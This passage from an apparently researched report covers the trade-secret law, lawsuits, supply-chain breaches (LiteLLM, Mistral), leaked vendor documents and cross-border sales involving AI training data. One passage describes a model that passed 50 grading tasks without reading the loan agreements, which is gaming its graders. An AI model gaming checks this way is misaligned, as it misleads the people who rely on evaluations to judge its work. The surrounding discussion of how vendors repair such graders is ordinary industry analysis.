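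Copyright also doesn't cover facts or methods. A rival can write a new rubric with the same criteria as a leaked one, or use a leaked filter setting or mixture of sources, without copying any protected text. A bare choice between two answers is too slight to protect, although the raters' written reasons may be long enough. The US Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that effort alone does not make a collection of facts original, so the money spent on raters doesn't strengthen a copyright claim. The copyright in most of the text in a pretraining corpus belongs to the people who wrote it, and the laboratory can claim at most the selection and arrangement.

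The European Union has a separate right for databases that required a substantial investment, and it may cover a corpus that a European company collected and checked. The EU's highest court has held that the investment must go into obtaining existing material rather than creating new data, so the right probably would not cover rankings that the company paid raters to produce.

Contracts can protect information that isn't a trade secret. xAI's agreement with its employees covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to the company's disadvantage. Under such a clause, the company has to show only that the employee signed the agreement and broke it, not that the information was hard to ascertain. A vendor can also promise a laboratory exclusivity by contract.

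A contract binds only the parties to it, however, so a laboratory can sue the contractor who leaked its rubric for breach of contract, but not the rival who received it. Related claims against the rival, such as interference with the employment contract, may also fail. OpenAI argued in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that California's trade-secret statute displaces other state claims that depend on the same alleged theft. On that view, a plaintiff who can't prove misappropriation by the rival has few other claims against that rival.

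### The lawsuits so far

The three best-known lawsuits over trade secrets at AI companies and their data vendors mainly concern source code and business documents. xAI brought two of them.

xAI first sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in August 2025. According to xAI, he copied company files to a personal account on July 25, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling his shares. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI noticed the copying on August 11, during a routine review of security logs, and alleges that Li then admitted it in a handwritten statement. He had renamed and compressed the files and deleted the logs from his laptop, but the company's software still had a record of the transfer.

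The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes what happened next. On September 2, xAI obtained a temporary order that required Li to hand over his devices and barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its files were gone. OpenAI withdrew its offer. The FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and he invoked his right not to incriminate himself. Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison per count. The judge let him refuse to answer individual questions but did not excuse him from giving evidence altogether.

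The complaint includes training data in a general list of what xAI protects as trade secrets. It describes what Li took only as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's. Later filings identified xAI's source code. The allegations against him do not mention any particular corpus, set of demonstrations or set of rankings.

In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited Li and seven others to get xAI's secrets. According to Beck Reed Riden's summary, the secrets listed in the amended complaint include Grok's source code, the processes for training and fine-tuning it, the design of computing clusters and data centres, and business plans. The training processes might include parts of a data recipe, but the list doesn't include a dataset.

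Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes the main reason: "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself." xAI had described what its employees did before they left, but it had not alleged facts from which a court could infer that OpenAI had asked for the files, received them or used them.

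The final complaint relied on a presentation Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI had said earlier that no such presentation took place. Lin dismissed the suit again on June 15, this time without leave to amend. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential.

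Scale AI's suit against Mercor, filed in San Francisco in September 2025, is closer to the data business. Scale's main allegation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025), is that Eugene Ling, who had managed its customer relationships, downloaded more than 100 documents to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. Mercor said in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor* that it had never opened the files and had offered to have Ling destroy them.

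The documents were mostly about customer strategy, and the published accounts don't mention any training data. The documents may still have revealed something about training data, because a vendor's plan for a large customer is likely to describe what the customer wants to buy, and so where its models are weak. No ruling or settlement in the case seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

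Two other prominent cases, Apple's suit against OpenAI and the prosecution of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, concern secrets other than datasets. xAI does claim its datasets as trade secrets in *xAI v. Bonta*, but it is challenging a disclosure law, and the case involves no theft. The lack of cases over stolen datasets is weak evidence that datasets are safe. An owner may not know about a theft, may settle it quietly, or may prefer not to discuss its training data in court.

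### What the owner has to prove

A plaintiff has to identify the secret precisely enough for the defendant to respond. This is hard for an AI system whose makers don't fully understand how it works. Beck Reed Riden cites the law professor John Villasenor, who warns that a plaintiff can't simply say that whatever its algorithm does is its trade secret. Data should be easier to identify. A laboratory can name a file, give its number of records and show when it was created. A compilation is harder, because the plaintiff has to explain which combination of sources was unknown, and so is a recipe, because the plaintiff has to separate its own discoveries from published methods. Courts can keep these descriptions under seal, but the opposing lawyers and experts still see them.

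The plaintiff must then connect the secret to the new employer. California, where many of these companies are based, rejects the idea that an employee who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. Beck Reed Riden explains that merely possessing a secret isn't misappropriation there. The plaintiff must allege facts showing that the defendant itself acquired, disclosed or used it.

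Most of the evidence is inside the defendant's systems, and the plaintiff normally gets access to it only if the suit survives an early motion to dismiss. After the first dismissal, xAI asked for six months to investigate. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Judge Lin refused because xAI should have investigated before suing. The order xAI had won against Li also weakened its later case. It had kept him from starting work at OpenAI, so the court had no basis for inferring that he had used the files there.

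Plaintiffs have sometimes proved use indirectly. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a company run by a former WeRide executive demonstrated advanced self-driving abilities ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert said the company could not have developed them independently in that time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. The argument would be weaker against a large AI laboratory, which releases models with new abilities every few months. It might work against a small company whose model suddenly became good at a specialised task for which the company had hired no experts.

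Shared errors may be better evidence of copying. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the rival's software had the same oddities and bugs as the original, which suggested that someone had copied the code. Training data also contains errors, even after careful review, and a model trained on a private set might reproduce its unusual wrong answers. One such answer would prove little, but independent developers are unlikely to reproduce dozens. The comparison is less useful for data that came from a widely used AI model, because two laboratories could have inherited the same errors from it.

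Loss is difficult to measure because the owner still has the data. The United States Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* allows damages for the owner's actual loss plus any further gain to the thief, or a reasonable royalty. These can produce very different sums. Suppose a vendor would sell a complex application to any laboratory for $300,000, but one laboratory buys it exclusively for $1.2 million, and someone then steals a copy. A royalty based on the ordinary licence would be $300,000. The buyer could instead claim the extra $900,000 it paid for the exclusivity it has lost. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court could add up to twice the damages, bringing the total to $900,000 with the royalty or $2.7 million with the claim for lost exclusivity.

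The thief's gain may be larger than either sum. It could include the cost of experiments that a stolen recipe made unnecessary, and a single large training run can cost millions of dollars. Experts with access to the defendant's systems could sometimes measure the benefit directly by training the model with and without the stolen data. That would be affordable for a small set of demonstrations, but a court is unlikely to order it for a pretraining corpus because it would require training the whole model again.

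### Remedies and the destruction of models

The table compares the main civil remedies in the DTSA with those that the European Union requires its members to provide.

| Remedy | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop using the secret | Yes, but a court can't bar someone from a job merely because of what they know | Yes, for long enough to remove the commercial advantage |
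| Seizure before trial | In extraordinary circumstances, without warning the defendant | Seizure of goods suspected of benefiting from the secret |
| Destruction | Not mentioned, though a court can order steps to protect the secret | Files that contain the secret, and goods that benefit significantly from it |
| Extra damages for wilful theft | Up to twice the ordinary damages | Not required |
| Time limit for suing | Three years after the owner discovered the theft, or should have | Set by each country, up to six years |

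Deleting stolen training data is easier than dealing with a model trained on it, which is a separate object and may be worth far more than the data. The law on destroying such a model is unsettled. Under the DTSA, a court can require "affirmative actions" to protect a trade secret. A plaintiff could argue that this includes deleting the model, particularly if the model can reproduce the data. The defendant would reply that the model's parameters aren't a copy of the data and that monetary compensation is enough. In exceptional circumstances, the DTSA also lets a court allow continued use in return for a royalty.

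The European wording is more favourable to the owner. A model can count as an infringing product if its characteristics benefit significantly from the stolen data. A court can then order the company to destroy the model, recall it from the market, or change it to remove the benefit. The court must consider whether the order is proportionate, including its effect on third parties. This would weigh heavily against such an order if the model had millions of users and the stolen examples were a thousandth of its post-training data. A company that had no reason to know of the theft may be able to pay compensation instead.

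The US has a precedent for deleting models, though not in trade-secret law. In a 2021 consumer-protection settlement, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a small photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos, because it had misled those users. No trade-secret judgment seems to have required a laboratory to destroy a frontier model, and a judge would probably order this only if shown proof that the theft was deliberate and that the laboratory benefited greatly from it.

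A less drastic order would often be possible. Laboratories save copies of a model between training stages. If the stolen data went into post-training, a court could order the developer to return to the last copy saved before that data was used and repeat the later stages without the data, which takes far less computing than pretraining. If the stolen data was in the pretraining corpus, the developer would have to train the model again from the beginning. Either order would also have to address any newer models trained on the original model's outputs.

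Remedies may come too late. xAI's suit against OpenAI lasted almost nine months and ended before the court reached the question of use. Practice tasks can become too easy for the leading models in that time, and an order to stop using them then does the thief little harm. Damages don't lose their value in this way, but they can be hard to collect if the thief is abroad, even where the DTSA applies. The Act covers conduct outside the country if someone committed part of the offence in the United States, so it would cover copying files from a Californian server even if the training took place in China.

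### Datasets that contain other firms' secrets

A laboratory can also be sued over what is in its own data. The bankers and other experts who write demonstrations and practice tasks are free to use everything they have learned about valuing companies. But if they copy a former employer's valuation model, or submit a client's contract with only the names changed, they are probably breaching a duty of confidentiality, and the file they hand over may contain someone else's trade secret.

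The laboratory's liability depends on what it knew or had reason to know. Lin's view that an employer may ask a new hire about past work suggests that a laboratory may ask a banker to write a typical merger analysis. Asking for the actual spreadsheet from the last merger, or accepting files that still have another company's name or confidentiality notice on them, would be much riskier. A laboratory can reduce the risk by telling contractors to invent their material, checking what they submit and requiring the vendor to pay for any claims, but these steps won't help much if the laboratory ignores obvious signs that the material is real.

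The data industry has the same problem with contractors who move between projects. Someone who has worked under one laboratory's rubric may reuse its criteria when writing for a competitor, perhaps without thinking of them as secret. Mercor's separate teams for important customers should make this less common.

The records of defunct start-ups are another source of risk. In 2026 their old chats, documents and code were for sale. A buyer can acquire the start-up's own secrets, but not those of its customers or partners, which the start-up held only because it had promised to protect them. A software company's chat archive is likely to include customers' technical problems, prices and unreleased plans. The buyer has reason to know this, because business archives usually contain such things. The customers may still be operating long after the start-up has closed.

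Removing names from an archive protects people's privacy better than it protects trade secrets. A description of a customer's manufacturing process still reveals the process after the customer's name is removed. If a model learns the process and repeats it to a competitor, the laboratory may have disclosed the secret as well as used it, and the customer may not find out until the competitor has it.

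## Breaches and leaks at data vendors and inside laboratories

Several of the best-documented leaks of training material in 2025 and 2026 happened at data vendors rather than at the laboratories that had ordered the work. The leaked material that outsiders have seen is mostly instructions, source lists and code. No laboratory seems to have publicly confirmed the theft of a complete training dataset.

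### Why vendors are easy targets

A vendor holds work for several competing laboratories. Mercor counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers, so one successful intrusion could reach the orders of all three. Mercor has separate teams for important customers, but this offers little protection if an intruder has the password to storage that all the teams share. Vendors are also young companies that have grown very quickly, and Mercor was about three years old when hackers breached it.

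Large vendors use tens of thousands of contractors, most of whom see only a small part of a project. If 100 people share 1,000 tasks equally, each sees 1% of the tasks, but all 100 need the complete guidelines. Any contractor can therefore leak the guidelines, while leaking the dataset would take many contractors acting together, or one reviewer or manager with wider access.

A large workforce makes such a leak likely even if nearly everyone is trustworthy. Suppose each contractor independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the guidelines in a given year. The chance that at least one of *n* contractors leaks them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 39% for 500 people and more than 99% for 5,000. The rate is invented, but the true one would have to be extremely low for guidelines used by thousands of people to stay secret for long.

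The tools for managing remote work create more copies of the data. Vendors send out instructions in shared documents and answer contractors' questions in chat channels. A year of answers about borderline cases may show what the laboratory wants more clearly than the guidelines do. Some vendors also have contractors run software that records their hours and takes screenshots, which can show the prompt, the files and a draft answer.

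Contractors can also leak material accidentally. The OpenAI contractors who lost their jobs for having AI do their work must have given the AI some material to work from. A contractor who pastes a task into another company's chatbot sends that company the prompt, and the chatbot's terms may allow the company to train on it.

### How hackers reached Mercor

The March 2026 breach at Mercor was a supply-chain attack, in which hackers tamper with software that their victims then install. Here they tampered with LiteLLM, a free library that connects an application to AI services from many companies. In its *Security Update*, LiteLLM says it suspects that the hackers got into the system that publishes the library with credentials stolen in an earlier attack on Trivy, a program that checks other software for security flaws.

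On March 24 they released two malicious versions on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install packages. TechInformed identifies the versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main copy of its source code, so a developer who read that copy before installing the package would have seen nothing wrong.

The malicious code collected passwords and access keys from the machines that installed it. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day and that the malicious code was removed within hours of its discovery. Removing the code did not cancel the stolen keys, which keep working until their owners replace them. LiteLLM was a good source of keys because a program that uses it usually needs one for each AI service it connects to.

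Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an automatically generated summary, later put the total at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated pipelines for building and testing software. The hackers seem to have attacked everyone who used the library, so they may not have set out to get training data.

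### What the hackers claimed to have

Security researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then announced that it had Mercor's data. Nolan writes that it was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, but that researchers at the security firm Wiz thought the two groups had begun working together.

BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* reports that Lapsus$ put roughly 4 terabytes of data up for auction. The gang listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users with their résumés, and 3 terabytes of stored files, including video interviews and identity documents. It also claimed to have data from Mercor's private network. Copying the listed data at 1 gigabit per second would take a little over nine hours.

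None of these categories is called training data, but the source code figure is suspiciously large. At 40 bytes a line, 939 gigabytes would be more than 23 billion lines, which no company of Mercor's size could have written. If the figure is genuine, most of the material must be something else, such as old versions, finished programs or data files. It may include training environments that laboratories paid for, since a vendor could easily store its copied office software and simulated companies alongside its own code, but nobody has shown this publicly.

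The samples that Lapsus$ published are better evidence than its list. According to Nolan, they appeared to include Slack messages, records from an internal ticketing system, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. A vendor's staff would discuss a customer's project in chat messages and tickets, so even this small sample could contain confidential instructions.

| Question | What is publicly established |
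|---|---|
| Did the LiteLLM attack affect Mercor? | Yes, Mercor confirmed it |
| Did Lapsus$ obtain Mercor's data? | Lapsus$ claimed so and published samples that looked like internal records |
| Did it obtain 4 terabytes? | Only Lapsus$ has given this figure |
| Did it obtain contractors' identity documents and interviews? | Lapsus$ listed them, and contractors sued over the breach |
| Did it obtain laboratories' datasets or instructions? | Unconfirmed reports said it might have, and OpenAI began checking |

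Mercor hired outside investigators and said it would communicate directly with customers and contractors, but it did not answer Nolan's questions about what Lapsus$ claimed. The laboratories may therefore know much more than the public does. Companies generally have to tell people when their personal data leaks, but a private company rarely has to announce that it has lost a customer's rubrics, so the public record of a breach like this one will tend to contain more about identity documents than about training data.

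### How the customers responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor within about two weeks of the malicious release. Benzinga, citing a WIRED report based on two sources, says the pause was indefinite and other laboratories were reconsidering their relationships with Mercor. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary data, and said the breach did not affect its users' data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also investigating.

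The evidence does not fully support The Next Web's claim that the attack exposed what may be the AI industry's most closely guarded secrets, the methods laboratories use to train their models. Meta's decision shows that it took the risk seriously, but a customer would have good reason to stop sending files to a vendor whose systems might still be insecure, even if the hackers had taken none of the customer's earlier files.

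The breach also led to a class action covering more than 40,000 people. Such suits concern harm to individuals, whose passports and interviews criminals may now have. No laboratory seems to have sued Mercor over lost training data.

Mercor kept growing despite losing Meta's work, and its valuation had doubled by November. The laboratories that stayed may have learned that their data was safe, or they may have decided that no other vendor could supply enough expert work or that whatever had leaked would soon be out of date.

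In August, police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom prosecutors accuse of being core members of TeamPCP. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports that Australian federal police, working with the FBI, linked the group to attacks on more than 1,000 organisations and the theft of login details from over half a million users. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a finding on whether any laboratory's dataset was taken from Mercor.

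### Documents left open to anyone

Three leaks in the summer of 2025 involved no hacking. In one of them, Business Insider found in June that Scale AI, then one of the largest data vendors, kept confidential project material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes dozens of documents containing training materials for Meta, Google and xAI as well as private emails. A contractor called the system "incredibly janky".

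Business Insider reported that some of Google's manuals described problems with Bard, its chatbot at the time, and how contractors should fix them. Files from an xAI project included about 700 prompts meant to make its model better at conversation. Meta's files included recordings that illustrated good and bad spoken prompts. A reader could learn from these documents which weaknesses each company was paying to correct. A rival could have used the xAI prompts directly, by writing answers to them or having another model do so, but 700 prompts for ordinary conversation would be cheap to replace.

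Strangers could also edit some of the documents. Someone who changed a rule in the guidelines could have caused contractors to produce bad data for days before a reviewer noticed, and that might hurt the laboratory more than a copy would help a rival. There is no report that anyone did this. Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing. Meta's recent investment of about $14 billion in Scale had already given its customers another reason to worry, and Google was reportedly withdrawing its work.

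In July 2025 Business Insider found a spreadsheet that Surge AI had made for people fine-tuning Anthropic's models. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, it stayed in an open Google Drive folder until the journalists pointed it out. Extracts from the Business Insider report, republished on infoDOCKET by Price (2025), describe more than 120 permitted websites, including Harvard, Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine. Reddit and The New York Times were forbidden.

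This list would have helped a competitor very little. A competitor would probably have guessed that the work covered medicine, law, finance and academic subjects, and any educated person could name most of the sites. The list was more useful to publishers. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the investment research company Morningstar, whose main sites were on the permitted list, told Business Insider that they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on their material.

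A second Surge document became public the same month. *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes guidelines for contractors on what chatbots may say about medical questions, sex, violence and hate speech. Such rules are among the most sensitive that a vendor holds, but Surge had last updated the document a year earlier, in July 2024, so it may no longer have reflected any customer's policy.

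A public link may not require a sign-in, so a vendor that discovers it has left a file public can close it but may never find out who has already copied it. Journalists reported the exposed files in the Surge and Scale cases, but a competitor who had found the same files would have had no reason to report them.

### Employees and accidents at laboratories

Laboratory employees have access to far more than contractors do, including the mixture tables and experimental results that vendors never see. But the accusations made public so far mostly concern something other than training data. None of xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li and its other departed engineers identifies a dataset. xAI says one of the others sent source code from his work laptop to his own device over a direct wireless link.

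The main criminal case, against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, concerns the chips and software in Google's data centres, but it helps show how long an insider can go unnoticed. According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from confidential files into a notes program on his laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He began in May 2022, and Google discovered those early uploads only in December 2023, when it searched his past network activity. By contrast, xAI found Li's copying after 17 days.

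Both companies detected the copying because the files passed through systems that kept records. An engineer who remembers that a certain source should make up 12% of the mix leaves no record. The lack of accusations about datasets could also mean that engineers prefer to take code because they expect to use it in their next job, that employers are better at noticing when code is taken, or that datasets are safe.

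Some insiders, like the whistleblowers behind the alleged Meta list, want to inform the public rather than a rival, and outside hackers can have the same aim. In July 2026, a hacker who had broken into Suno, an AI music company, gave the news site 404 Media details of Suno's training sources. *Un hacker pirate Suno et dévoile comment l'IA musicale a pillé YouTube* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that they included YouTube, the streaming service Deezer and the lyrics site Genius. This is probably the clearest recent case of an intruder getting information about training data from a developer itself. The published details are most useful to musicians and record companies with a claim against Suno.

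Laboratories also publish secrets by mistake. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) found that Anthropic had left information about an unreleased model in a publicly readable data store. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that, the same month, a packaging error put about 500,000 lines of source code into a release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Nobody seems to have found a training dataset in either leak, but similar errors in ordinary folder settings and release scripts could expose a 5-gigabyte file of demonstrations.

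### The theft of Mistral's code

Mistral AI, a French laboratory, lost internal code in May 2026 in another supply-chain attack by TeamPCP. Mistral publishes the parameters of many of its models but keeps its data secret. A statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* lists the datasets and the training logic among the company's proprietary assets. A thief who wanted to reproduce its models would therefore look for both.

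The attack started with TanStack, a popular collection of free tools for building websites. TeamPCP added a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which reached a Mistral developer's machine. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports that the worm then published altered versions of the packages that Mistral's customers use to connect to its models. Each stayed online for about three hours on the night of May 11. The JavaScript versions didn't work, but the Python version collected credentials from customers' Linux machines. LiteLLM had also passed malicious software on to its users two months earlier.

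TeamPCP then advertised about 450 of Mistral's code repositories, around 5 gigabytes, for $25,000. It said the files covered training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* quotes Mistral's reply to another news site. The company confirmed that hackers had compromised a code management system, but said the affected data was not part of its core repositories. It also said its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were not affected.

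If that is accurate, the thieves didn't get Mistral's main datasets, which are presumably kept in the research environments. The archive is also too small to be a pretraining corpus, since even OLMo 2's takes up more than 4,000 times as much space. But at 5 gigabytes, it is about the size of OLMo 2's entire SFT set, so it is large enough to hold demonstrations or rankings.

The repository names give a few more hints about their contents. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* lists some of the advertised repositories, including "mistral-finetune-internal", "finetuning-feedback" and "surge-validators". The second could hold people's ratings of answers or a program for collecting them. The third may refer to the vendor Surge AI or to something unrelated. The advertisement included no sample files, so a buyer could check only the names.

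Training code can also reveal part of a data recipe. The configuration file for a training run normally lists the datasets and sets their proportions and the number of times each is repeated. A competitor with these files would learn how Mistral uses its data without having the data. It is not known whether the stolen repositories included any such files, and Mistral's statement that its core repositories were safe makes it less likely that the thieves got current ones.

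The asking price was about the cost of a dozen expensive practice tasks. Criminals may not know what such files are worth, and established companies would not dare to bid openly. TeamPCP threatened to release everything free if nobody bought within a week. It also promised to sell to only one buyer, but the buyer could not enforce that promise as it could a vendor's contract. In September another advertisement offered Mistral's source code. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Mistral denied any intrusion, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that the code looked much like the code from May. If it was the same code, Mistral was still dealing with copies from the first theft four months later.

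### How the routes compare

The table shows what each route requires and yields. The last column is based on only one or two cases per route, so other incidents could take much more or less time to discover.

| Route | Access needed | What someone could take | When the owner would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software package | One machine that installs the package while it is online | Anything the stolen keys open, possibly for several customers | The package within hours or days, the stolen data perhaps only when criminals advertise it |
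| Document with an open link | The link | Guidelines, source lists, sample prompts | When a journalist or another outsider reports it |
| Contractor | A place on the project | The complete guidelines and a small share of the records | When the text appears in public, if it ever does |
| Laboratory employee | A work account, or just a good memory | Recipes, whole post-training sets, results of experiments | Weeks to more than a year for copied files, possibly never for remembered results |
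| Accidental publication | An internet connection | Whatever the laboratory exposed | When an outsider reports it |

A thief who wanted a whole post-training dataset would do best with an employee's account or stolen keys to a vendor's storage. An employee knows which files matter, while a hacker with stolen keys may have to search through terabytes of interviews and old code. TeamPCP's attacks collected keys from so many companies that it could hardly have examined them all closely. The guidelines are much easier to get, because everyone who works on a project has to receive them.

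Public cases are a poor guide to how often rivals obtain data in these ways. Lapsus$ and TeamPCP advertised what they had because they wanted payment, and the contractors and whistleblowers spoke to journalists because they wanted publicity. A company that intended to train on stolen data would keep quiet, and the victim might too. In early 2023, for example, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. OpenAI told its employees that April, but The New York Times made it public only in July 2024.

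## Sale of the same or similar data to competitors

The company that built a laboratory's data can often sell something similar to a rival, so the rival may not need a breach or a disloyal employee. Vendors make money by using the same software, staff and experience for many customers. Most of this reuse is ordinary business, though some is unlawful.

### What a vendor is free to sell

Suppose a laboratory pays a vendor for 2,000 practice tasks about loan agreements, and a competitor then asks the same vendor for help with finance. The table shows four things the vendor could offer the competitor and how US law would probably treat each one.

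| What the vendor sells | Contract with the first laboratory | Trade-secret law |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 tasks, after promising the first laboratory exclusive use | Breach | Misappropriation if the laboratory owns the tasks, less certain if it has only an exclusive licence |
| The same tasks, if the first laboratory bought them without exclusivity | Allowed | Lawful |
| New finance tasks, built with know-how from the first project | Depends on the confidentiality terms | Lawful if the vendor uses only general skill, misappropriation if it uses the laboratory's secret specifications, rubrics or test results |
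| General services, such as recruiting bankers and checking their work | Allowed, unless the vendor agreed not to work for competitors | Lawful |

The outcome in the first row depends on who owns the tasks. If the laboratory owns them, the vendor breaches a duty by disclosing the laboratory's secret. If the vendor kept ownership and only promised not to sell to anyone else, the laboratory clearly has a contract claim. It could also argue that its exclusive licence makes it an owner under the DTSA, whose definition includes some licence holders. The competitor is liable only if it had reason to know of the breach.

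An exclusivity clause may cover less than the buyer assumes. A contract can reserve the tasks for one customer but let the vendor keep the simulated office in which agents perform them. A competitor might then get the same software with different tasks.

Even when the vendor is allowed to resell the tasks, it usually can't reveal why the first laboratory wanted them. A salesperson who tells the competitor that the first laboratory's model overlooks exceptions in loan agreements is probably disclosing a secret.

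New tasks based on earlier experience are the hardest to judge. The vendor may rehire the same lawyers but is not allowed to give them the first laboratory's list of its model's mistakes. Suppose, however, that the laboratory tells the vendor its model passed 50 tasks without reading the agreements. The vendor repairs the graders, and its engineers will design later graders to prevent the same trick. A court would have to decide whether knowledge of the trick was the laboratory's secret or had become part of the engineers' skill.

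Dagher argues that years of such feedback have concentrated know-how in a few vendors, and cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75% of the market. A laboratory that pays for custom work therefore also helps its vendor build better products for competitors.

Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an account of the Chinese data market, lists stolen data and the secret retention of data among the vendor abuses that buyers have uncovered.

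### Meta's stake in Scale AI

A laboratory also has to consider who owns its vendor. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

At the time, Scale held confidential work for Meta's competitors Google, OpenAI and xAI. Meta's 49% stake gave it no automatic right to read these customers' files, and Scale still had to keep their work confidential. But Scale now had a reason to favour Meta, and Wang had run Scale when it took the competitors' orders. He probably knew which skills some of them were trying to improve, and he could take that knowledge to Meta without copying any files.

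Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because rival laboratories feared strategic and technical leaks. OpenAI also stopped using Scale, citing the conflict of interest. The mere possibility of a leak drove these customers away, since nobody seems to have shown that Scale gave Meta another customer's data. Surge AI, which had no outside investors, took some of the work. Buteau concludes that neutrality is now part of what a vendor sells.

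The same conflict may be developing in China. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that UniPat, a data vendor less than a year old, was in talks to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba was reportedly leading the investment, and Tencent was taking part. The investors would together own about 12%, much less than Meta's share of Scale, but another Chinese laboratory would still have to decide whether to reveal its model's weaknesses to a company partly owned by two competitors.

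### Sales to Chinese laboratories

US export rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China but don't cover most training data, so an American vendor can generally sell data to a Chinese laboratory if it keeps its promises to other customers.

Most discussion of this trade goes back to a Forbes report of August 5, 2026, which the newsletter Roko's Basilisk summarises in *The $500M Side Door*. Forbes described sales teams from American vendors meeting Chinese laboratories at a machine learning conference in Seoul. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. The vendor AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and Surge's chief executive had travelled to China to meet laboratory executives.

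Forbes also reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The sourcing for this figure is weak. It came from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who sell data themselves and who attributed it to market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) adds that the figure covers data labelling in general and that Forbes gave no separate amount for training environments. Dagher repeats the figure as "over $500 million" without a new source.

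The known sales account for only a small part of the $500 million. Forbes put Mercor's Chinese revenue at about 2% of its total for the second quarter. If Mercor earned 50% to 60% of its $614 million half-year revenue in that quarter, its Chinese revenue was $6 million to $7 million, or somewhat under $30 million a year. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million brings the total to about $80 million. Surge, Turing and smaller vendors would have to account for the other $420 million.

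Z Finance puts China's core budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, a little under $300 million. Forbes's estimate for American vendors alone is well above that, though the two may count different things, since the Forbes figure could include a lot of simple labelling. It seems safe to say that Chinese laboratories spend at least tens of millions of dollars a year with American vendors, but the evidence for half a billion is poor.

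The news site ChinaTalk published its own investigation on November 11. According to EconoTimes, the investigation connected nine companies with work for Chinese laboratories, though the evidence and type of work varied. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold training environments for software engineering to Alibaba. ChinaTalk also warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have dangerous uses, but it did not establish that any vendor had sold them to China. Tencent requested cybersecurity data, which shows only that there was a potential buyer.

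How much the purchases helped is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Kourabi and Patel's report, wrote in January 2026 that it believed Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these had played "a huge part" in improving the companies' models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. SemiAnalysis reasoned that new skills such as making slides and spreadsheets come from additional RL training. That is plausible, but a laboratory could get the same improvement from environments it built itself, and SemiAnalysis didn't publish a comparison of purchased and internally built environments.

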